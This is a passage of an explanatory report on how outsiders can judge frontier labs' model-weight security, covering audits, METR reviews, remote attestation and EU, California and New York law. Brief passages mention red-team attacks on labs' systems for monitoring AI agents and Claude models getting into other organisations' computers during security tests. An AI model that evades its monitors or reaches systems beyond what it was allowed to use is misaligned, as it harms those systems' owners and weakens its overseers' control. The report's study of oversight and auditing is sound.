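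Dozens of websites repeated the claim within a day, but they add no evidence because they all rely on the same newspaper. Some also changed the claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) keeps the wording "at or just below level three", whereas Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both labs below level three.

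Two former US officials supported the story under their own names. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. Rosen's remark is more useful because it addresses the companies' security level. But Faisal doesn't explain how Rosen knows, and if Rosen relied on the same reviews, the remark isn't independent evidence.

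Anthropic's objection is serious. Reviewers without access can't read the six caveats that Anthropic blacked out, try to break through a layer of defence, or count the people who can copy the weights. They may have talked to current or former employees, who could know a lot about one system and little about the rest. They might underrate a lab that keeps its best defences secret, or overrate one that hasn't put most of its documented defences in place.

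Reviewers need much less access to show that a lab falls short of a security level than to show that it has reached it. SL4, for example, adds about 40 measures to SL3, and a lab needs all of them. Reliable evidence from a former employee or a public document that one is missing would show that a lab hasn't reached SL4, while confirming that it has would require checking all 40. Even if a lab had a 98% chance of having each measure, independently of the others, it would have only about a 45% chance of having them all.

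The reply also doesn't refute the main conclusion. Anthropic objected to how RAND made the assessments, but four months earlier it had itself put state attackers who use unknown flaws out of scope. It had also excluded sophisticated insiders, and RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an insider with access. Anthropic's own account therefore fits "just below SL3" rather well, but doesn't prove it, because a lab's defences could stop attackers the lab hasn't promised to stop.

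Outsiders have less evidence of weak security at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable list of the attackers it can't stop, so outsiders have to rely on the unnamed sources and on Rosen. Hacktron's break-in is consistent with their claims but doesn't confirm them. If OpenAI looks slightly better than Anthropic, that may only be because it has disclosed less about its weaknesses.

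An outsider can be fairly confident that Anthropic could not reliably keep a determined state from stealing its weights in 2026, and somewhat less confident that the same is true of OpenAI. The public evidence is too coarse to show whether either lab is slightly above or below SL3. Anthropic could help answer that question by giving RAND, or another reviewer it doesn't control, the access that Anthropic says RAND lacked.

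## Reviewers with confidential access and published conclusions

If Anthropic gave RAND confidential access, RAND would have to keep most of what it saw confidential, but it could still publish a conclusion. That would tell outsiders more than a private audit report does, though less than full disclosure would. Investors similarly rely on an accountant's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the invoices. Outsiders would still have to trust someone, but it could be the reviewer instead of the lab. How much they gain depends on what the reviewer saw and whether it was free to publish bad news.

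### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such reviews. It proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including how it protects its weights, and state how much confidence each audit justifies on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, so they have an interest in the idea being widely adopted.

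The AALs are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which describe how well a lab protects its weights. An AAL describes how sure the auditor is, and an auditor could be very sure that a lab's protection is poor.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Obvious gaps between policies and documents; dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | The company's statements are true |
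| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | Negligence; differences between policy and practice in the areas examined | Those areas are typical, and the company isn't deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat |

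The biggest change comes at AAL-3, where auditors begin to look for lies as well as mistakes and carelessness. At AAL-2 and below, a company that lied consistently would probably get away with it. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations where the parties have strong reasons to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. In January they thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with current technology, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year. They also call their cost estimates very uncertain.

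### A company's best-kept system

An auditor can be right about the system they examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this problem "portfolio blindness". A lab has many models and many versions of each, including research models, previews for partners and copies in customers' data centres. If the auditor examines only the flagship product, a good result may not apply to the rest. A related mistake is to examine the service customers use, with its login checks and request limits, and overlook the storage and training clusters behind it.

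Suppose a lab keeps equally valuable weights in five systems. Four of them each have a 2% chance of a theft in a given year, and the fifth, a neglected research cluster, has a 30% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.98^4 × 0.70), or about 35%. An auditor who examined only one of the first four systems could truthfully report a risk of 2%.

The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. The scope statements for the labs' certificates name commercial products, while Anthropic's strongest known model in August was one it used only internally. Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, because the auditor might otherwise never learn that a system exists.

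### Counting the people who can copy the weights

Suppose a lab claims that at most 20 people can copy its weights, the limit RAND sets for SL3. Brundage and colleagues don't discuss this example, but their levels give a good idea of the evidence an auditor would need.

The auditor first has to decide what "can copy" means. The lab may have an official list of 14 people with permission. But an administrator who can edit that list can add themselves and then copy the weights. So can an engineer who can, without anyone else's approval, change the software on the machines that hold the weights. If 25 administrators who aren't on the list can edit it on their own, at least 39 people can copy the weights. The claim should also cover every copy of every model worth stealing, including copies in rented data centres. AI agents complicate the count, because an agent that runs under an employee's account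 may have all of that employee's permissions.

At AAL-1, the auditor would read the access policy, ask for the list of people with access to one model, and interview the head of security. This could reveal that the list has 35 names, or that nobody had put the policy into effect. But the lab supplies the list, so if it had 14 names, the auditor could say only that the lab's records list 14 people with access to this model and that nothing contradicted those records.

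At AAL-2, the auditor would watch staff export the permissions directly from the system that enforces them, work out who could change them, and compare the result with logs of who had opened the files. The auditor would also ask engineers how they would get a copy of the weights in an emergency, since they may know an undocumented shortcut. The remaining weakness is sampling. If the lab stores weights in 40 places, one of which has careless permissions, an auditor who examines ten at random has a 75% chance of missing it, and one who examines 30 still has a 25% chance. The auditor also can't sample a place that the lab has left off its inventory.

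An AAL-3 auditor would have continuous access to permission systems across the company, would get an alert when a twenty-first person gained access, and could inspect any cluster. They would also check whether the lab had left any machines out of its inventory when accounting for its computing power. Someone other than the lab would pay them. A lab could still deceive this auditor by tampering with the monitoring.

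At AAL-4, the auditor would no longer rely on the lab's own logs. Chips would prove what software they were running, several independently chosen teams would inspect the buildings at short notice, and employees could earn a reward for reporting an undeclared copy. The auditor could then publish almost the same claim as the lab, that no more than 20 people can copy the weights, and a sceptical reader would have good reason to believe it.

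At every level, the auditor would publish the conclusion and keep the evidence, such as the names of the 20 people, private.

### Who would check the auditors

The experiment in Gujarat showed what can happen when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies. The new body would be a nonprofit that writes standards, accredits auditors, inspects their work and withdraws accreditation from bad ones. The government would have the final say on its standards. For AAL-3 audits, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted reports.

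This is much stricter than the peer reviews of SOC 2 auditors, in which an accounting firm picks its own reviewer. The body could also run a public website listing each lab's auditor and latest results, so outsiders would no longer rely on the lab to publish them.

The PCAOB's record is mixed, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest. A similar body for AI would face further difficulties. Few people have the skills to audit a leading lab, so if the body banned one auditor, there might be nobody to take over. Its files would also describe the weaknesses of every leading lab, making it an attractive target for spies trying to get into those labs.

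An oversight body alone wouldn't change who pays auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was still no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

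### What METR has reviewed at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit whose SOC 2 report served as an example earlier, has come closest to practicing this middle way. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. METR warned at the time that its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game the review. It read another unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

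In May, METR (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic, finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR criticised a survey of how staff used the models, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. METR had seen some of that evidence through other projects, but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

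The August risk report led to two more reviews. The one by Jurkovic and colleagues, on misaligned models, was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The section they reviewed includes less than a page on weight security, which Anthropic describes as one of the things that can block a misbehaving model. The reviewers read this description but did not test the controls.

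The other review shows more clearly what confidential access can add. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

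Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it gave an impression that the private one didn't, and an outsider couldn't have noticed the difference. The same could easily happen with weight security. For example, a lab could truthfully announce that "fewer than 50 people" have access when its records show that 49 do and that the number is rising.

### What readers gained and lost in November

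METR published a much deeper study on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, benchmarks, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. In time and access, the study looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1, although it did not cover the whole company. METR studied only how much faster Anthropic's research had become, so it did not assess the company's security.

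METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states this at the top and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the information might speed up other developers. METR's agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers knew that the published argument was incomplete. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered an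 earlier pilot with four companies, METR could say that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from noted exceptions.

Readers of the November study got an estimate from people who didn't work for Anthropic, along with a range and a warning, but they couldn't check how METR got from the evidence to the estimate. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR's estimate from public benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to imply that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. He would have preferred fewer redactions but still thinks the report was worth having, and he suggests that Congress ask for the full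 version.

A review of weight security would probably need at least as many redactions, but readers might lose less. Experts can disagree about what the same data on research speed means, but a second reviewer with the same access could definitively check whether an administrator can add names to an access list. The more a security review consists of such facts, the less outsiders have to rely on the reviewer's judgement.

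### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and its office is in a shared building that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR's employees would often fail the independence rules for accountants, which can disqualify an auditor who has lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

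Anthropic changed the terms a month later, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In the November study, by contrast, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

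The new terms answer some of Gyges's objections. METR also depends less on the labs for money than an ordinary auditor does. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August, and the May review is evidence that METR will publish criticism. But the social ties remain, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement. Anthropic compares the embedded researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss examiners because it dislikes their findings.

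Having reviewers use company laptops and desks also helps protect the lab's secrets. Every reviewer with deep access is another person an intelligence service could approach, and METR had two security incidents of its own in 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend monitored devices, work on the lab's premises, and splitting an audit so that no one reviewer sees everything. These precautions make a review safer but slower, and splitting the audit makes it harder for one person to spot a problem that involves several systems.

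### The missing review of weight security

By early December, METR had not listed a review of any lab's weight security, and no other organisation appears to have published one after seeing a lab's confidential evidence. SOC 2 auditors have access to that evidence, but their reports are private. According to Anthropic, RAND did not have access.

The closest attempts have tested defences related to weight security. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and associated security systems, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported similar results at OpenAI, also after three weeks. It's slightly alarming that one or two people could find new flaws so quickly. But both tests targeted defences against the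 labs' own AI agents, so the results don't show whether a human thief could reach the weights.

In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a system for running its Gemini models on sensitive personal data. The British security firm NCC Group had examined it for several months and published its findings, including that timing could sometimes reveal who had sent a request. Google treated this problem as low-risk. The review shows that a lab can let outsiders inspect sensitive infrastructure and publish real flaws, but it was about protecting users' data from Google, not Gemini's weights from thieves.

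METR may also investigate how Claude models got into other organisations' computers during security tests. In August, Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR. On 5 December, the front page of METR's website featured an investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident but no equivalent for Anthropic.

Preparing for METR's review had already helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had turned up three incidents. While collecting records for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic might eventually have found the January incident without the review, but it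 had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic's other large partnership is with Accenture, a consulting firm that will evaluate models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's description of the work doesn't mention weight security.

### How a chip can prove what it is running

Everything described so far depends on trusting what someone says. Remote attestation reduces the need for that trust by letting a computer prove mathematically, to someone far away, which software it has started.

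It works roughly as follows. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, it computes a "hash" of each program before running it. A hash is a short number, typically 256 bits, that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the program. The chip combines the hashes into a running total, *M*:

*M*(new) = H(*M*(old), H(program))

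Here H is the hash function. Removing a program from *M*, or finding a different set of programs that gives the same result, would take an impossible amount of computing.

The person checking the machine then sends it a random number. The chip uses its secret key to sign that number together with *M*. The signature shows that the answer came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that it isn't a recording of an old answer. If *M* has the expected value, the machine started exactly the expected software.

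A lab can use this to protect weights directly by storing them encrypted and setting up a key server that releases the decryption key only to machines with an approved *M*. An intruder who installs a program to copy the weights changes *M*, so the machine doesn't get the key when it restarts. Confidential computing, which RAND recommends for SL4, depends on this kind of check.

This doesn't yet help outsiders, who don't know what software an approved *M* stands for. They need a public log. The operator adds an entry for every approved version of the software and can't change or delete entries without being detected. The log combines all the entries into a single hash, so anyone who saved last month's hash can check that last month's entries are still there. Checking that a particular version is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

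### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced the best-known example in June 2024. When a request to its AI features is too demanding for a phone, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. Apple wanted to be able to prove that its own staff couldn't read these requests.

Before sending anything, the phone gets signed statements from a group of servers. It compares each server's software with the public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged version can decrypt it. If Apple installed a version that saved people's requests, phones wouldn't send requests to it unless Apple had put that version in the log. Apple also left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use, so that nobody could use them to look at requests.

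Apple promised to publish the software behind each log entry within 90 days. Researchers can run it on their own Macs and look for flaws. Apple has also released some of the source code and offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious attacks. The log only makes a bad version visible, so somebody still has to read the software and recognise the flaw.

Apple's system works well partly because customers' phones do the checking, so Apple can't get around it by persuading one auditor. Model weights have no equivalent check by customers' devices, because the lab owns both the weights and the server that releases the key. If the lab approves carelessly written software, no customer's device will stop working. Outsiders could learn about it only if the lab published its log or showed it to a reviewer.

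### What labs have done with attestation

In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published research on a design in which machines would decrypt weights and customer data only after such a check. Anthropic presented the design as research, not as its existing service. Brundage and colleagues mention a test in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips so that an evaluator could test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The test used only small systems that don't serve customers.

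No lab is known to publish a log that would let outsiders check how it protects its weights. One reason may be that a lab's software for running models is a trade secret, and Apple's approach would require publishing it. Instead, a confidential reviewer could read the code at the lab, confirm that it contains no way to export the weights, and publish only its hash. The lab's machines would then prove that they were running software with that hash. Outsiders would have to trust the reviewer about what the code does, but not about whether the lab was still using it six months later. This would do much to solve the problem of SOC 2 reports and other reviews being out of date by the time anyone reads them.

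### What attestation cannot show

Attestation covers only participating machines, so a second copy of the weights in a forgotten storage account or on a drive in a desk produces no signed statement. An AAL-3 auditor's accounting of computing power wouldn't necessarily find the copy either, because storing a model uses none of the many chips that secretly training one would require.

Dishonest staff could also steal weights through the approved software. Legitimate work sometimes requires copying weights, for example to a new data centre, so the software has to let some people do it. If it requires two approvals, a thief can bribe two people, and the machine will still correctly report that it is running approved software. The log might record the copying if the lab designed it to, but the weights would already be gone.

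The approved software can also contain flaws that the reviewer missed. A hash proves only that a program is the one the reviewer examined. An attacker might exploit a flaw after the machine has started, without changing *M*.

Finally, the key in the chip has to stay secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors and used them to forge statements, including ones that undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not a data centre technician, or the lab itself if it wanted to deceive an auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore include surprise inspections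 and taking hardware apart in AAL-4.

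## What laws and government schemes require labs to show

METR can review a lab only while the lab agrees to it, and a SOC 2 auditor examines the system the lab chooses. A law can take those choices away, but so far legislators have mostly required labs to describe how they protect their weights, and have seldom required anyone to test whether the description is true.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Article 55* requires these companies to evaluate their models and provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". The cybersecurity duty therefore covers the machines that hold the weights, which none of the labs' certificates mentions.

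Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release of a model at an acceptable level. Signing is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

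Each signatory writes down a "security goal" that states which attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects. The code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, but a leading lab may well expect them, so whether its goal must cover them is open to argument. The code also lists security measures, such as keeping a register of every device and location that stores the weights, but a company can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective.

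A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would have no reason to steal such a model. But if the best open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, the security commitment will stop covering a leading model within about a year.

Signatories report on each model and its security measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The public gets at most a summary, which a company has to publish only as far as it helps people assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may leave out anything that would weaken its security or reveal commercial secrets.

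Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models, order recalls, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Access to a model mainly helps officials see how it behaves. To find out how many people can copy its weights, they would need the lab's permission records and logs. They could ask for these, but they would have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public might hear about a weakness only if the Commission penalised the lab for it.

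### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version closely follows California's law.

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. Among other things, it must cover how they protect "unreleased model weights" from tampering or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Neither law defines "unreleased". It most sensibly means any weights the lab hasn't published, since the weights of a model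 on sale to customers are just as worth stealing, but a lab could argue that it covers only models it hasn't launched.

*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" weight security. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. New York's frameworks should therefore be a little more informative, but neither state sets a minimum level of security. A lab could comply by promising only to encrypt its weights and restrict access to authorised staff, and then doing so.

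These laws turn a lab's promises into legal duties. If a lab's framework allows only 20 people to copy its weights but 400 can, the state's attorney general can sue. The attorney general can also sue over materially false statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But a lab that promises nothing specific faces much less legal risk, so its lawyers have good reason to remove specific limits from the framework.

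The fines are also small for a large company. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A lab with yearly revenue of $50 billion earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly revenue would cost the same lab $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

A lab may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Neither law automatically requires the lab to send the full text to the state, though New York's regulator may write a rule requiring labs to submit their frameworks. For now, a lab could redact an entire passage on weight security, and state officials reading the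 framework would see no more of that passage than the public does.

New York's amended RAISE Act no longer requires the stronger check described in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an annual independent audit of each large developer's safety and security protocols with a published summary. In both states, a developer's framework must cover how it uses third parties to assess its safeguards, but the law doesn't specify what those third parties must examine.

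| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on weight security | Set a goal for which attackers to stop, and meet it | Publish security practices and follow them | Publish security practices in detail and follow them |
| What officials receive | A report on each model, with its security measures | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use of models | The same |
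| What the lab may withhold from the public | Details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, with a reason | The same |
| What the public learns | A summary, where it helps with systemic risks | The framework, a report on each new model, and yearly anonymised figures on incidents | The same, and a list of the large developers that have registered |
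| When the lab must report a theft of weights | Within five days | Within 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury | Within 72 hours, if the theft leads to death or injury |

### A theft that nobody has to report

In both states, accessing or copying model weights without authorisation is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (last row of the table).

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a lab's best model, and the lab notices the next day. Nobody has been hurt, so the theft alone doesn't require a report to California or New York. If the stolen copy helps somebody make a weapon a year later, the lab has to report the theft once it learns of the connection, but it may never learn of it. The information would have been most useful to a state agency in the first few days after the theft, when other labs could still have looked for the same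 intruder.

New York's original act defined safety incidents more broadly. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the definition covered events that demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm, which could include the compromise of model weights. A theft of weights could therefore have counted before it hurt anyone. The EU code is closer to that version because signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of weights.

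The public can't use records requests to obtain the reports that labs file in California or New York. California will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York will start a year later. There are so few large developers that even a total of one might lead people to guess which lab filed.

### Employees who report a weakness

California's SB 53 also protects some employees who could reveal a security weakness before a theft. It covers those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For these protections, the law defines such incidents more broadly and includes weight thefts that lead to property damage, so an engineer who guards the weights would probably be covered.

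Such an employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The engineer who finds that 400 people have access, when the framework promises 20, could report it as a violation of SB 53. If the lab dismissed the engineer, who then showed that the report had contributed to the decision, the lab would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

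The protection doesn't cover talking to journalists. It also covers only employees, so an outside auditor or penetration tester who found the same 400 accounts couldn't rely on it. Other staff at the lab can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have only the state's general labour law.

### Federal law and government tests

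At the end of March 2026, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) described American regulation of these models as led by the states "in the absence of federal legislation". An older federal rule, adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023, could matter after a theft. It requires publicly listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. That test protects shareholders, so a very large company might not disclose the theft of one model's weights if it decided the loss wouldn't affect its results much, even if the theft endangered other people.

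SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave outsiders with less information than they have now. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that Congress should not simply copy California's law. ARI wants agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards, and it praised the RAISE Act, before it was amended, for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections.

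The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates models for labs that volunteer. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the product operates for its user. This government security test covered a product, not the systems that hold the model weights.

Government teams have more experience with simulated attacks than most labs could buy. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes an eight-month exercise in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA imitated a foreign state and broke into a federal agency. Commercial tests usually last two or three months. Some government teams also use classified intelligence about how Chinese and Russian hackers work. CISA published its findings without naming the agency.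 It could do the same for an AI lab, although there are so few leading labs that readers might guess which one it was.

Labs have reasons to hesitate about government testing, which could disrupt their work, expose their secrets, or lead to findings that bring more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which the government's attackers and the lab's defenders work side by side. Staffing is another obstacle because CISA's team lost people to budget cuts in early 2025.

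### What happened in other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how governments and industries have enforced security in other sectors by comparing US schemes for chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They count seven schemes, though one of their tables lists eight, including FedRAMP. They also interviewed 17 people, relatively few of whom worked at AI labs. Companies publish so little about their security that the researchers couldn't determine which scheme protects best.

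Two federal cases offer good evidence that companies' own assurances are unreliable. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves. When it began checking a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors declare that they met its security rules, and audits in 2019 found that some didn't even require a second factor at login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. California and New York rely on roughly the arrangement that failed in both cases, since labs describe their own practices and no inspector routinely checks them.

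Inspections can fail too. Researchers tested the scanning tools that check shops for the payment-card standard and found that some missed known flaws, so shops with serious weaknesses got certificates. Inspectors can also be too few. At one point the health department had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. Staffing would be much easier for an AI regulator, because 60 inspectors could spend months at every leading lab.

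A scheme also needs legal force that lasts. Some electricity companies didn't fully follow their industry's voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress made standards enforceable. CISA can no longer enforce the chemical scheme, which lost its legal authority in 2023.

### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues use these lessons to sketch four ways to improve security at AI labs.

The strictest is a set of mandatory standards, which a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce. Labs training with more than 10^26 operations would have to defend their models against states, roughly at SL3 to SL4. Inspectors would visit, government teams would try to break in, and labs would have to report significant incidents within 72 hours, including any unauthorised access, even if it hurt no one. For the worst violations, fines would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day,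 up to perhaps 2% of yearly revenue. A lab with yearly revenue of $50 billion would reach that limit, $1 billion, after about 200 days. The institute could also stop a lab from training new models.

A second option would extend FedRAMP, the existing approval scheme for government cloud services, to the developers of the models that agencies use. Approval would then cover how a lab develops a model, which approval of the cloud service alone may not cover. The most sensitive uses would require SL5. A lab would choose its own assessor from an approved list, and could avoid the process by not selling to the government.

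Alternatively, the labs could form a consortium that writes standards, accredits auditors and certifies members. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its decisions. The fourth option is to leave labs to regulate themselves while the government helps with standards, intelligence about attackers, staff vetting and penetration tests.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | Government penetration tests | Public register |
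|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | High | High | High | Yes, for the riskiest developers | No, but the regulator can name labs that fail |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | No; approved private assessors test | None proposed |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | No; private auditors test | Yes, of certified models |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the lab wants them | None proposed |

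The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They fit the history of the other industries fairly well, but no lab has tried any of these schemes, and the first "high" could easily become a "medium" if a government had too few inspectors.

The industry scheme's public register would help outsiders in a way that the security rating doesn't capture, because anyone could see that a model was missing from it. People can't normally tell whether a lab has a clean SOC 2 report. Outsiders would learn less about ordinary results from the mandatory scheme, because its yearly report would leave out the labs' names and a lab would normally get 30 to 90 days to fix a problem before the regulator considered publishing it. They would get the most from a combination of the two, in which government teams did the testing and a public register listed the result.

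### The case against mandates

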